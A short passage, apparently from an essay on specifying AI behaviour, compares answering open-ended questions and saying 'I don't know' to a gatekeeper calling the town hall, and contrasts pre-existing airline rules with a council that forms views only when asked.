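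Of the three problems, this one is most like specifying intent, because it covers questions of every kind and nobody can write out all the right answers in advance. Saying "I don't know" also resembles a keeper calling the town hall about something odd at the gate. But the airline's rules existed before the passenger asked, whereas the council may have no view about toy cars until the keeper calls.
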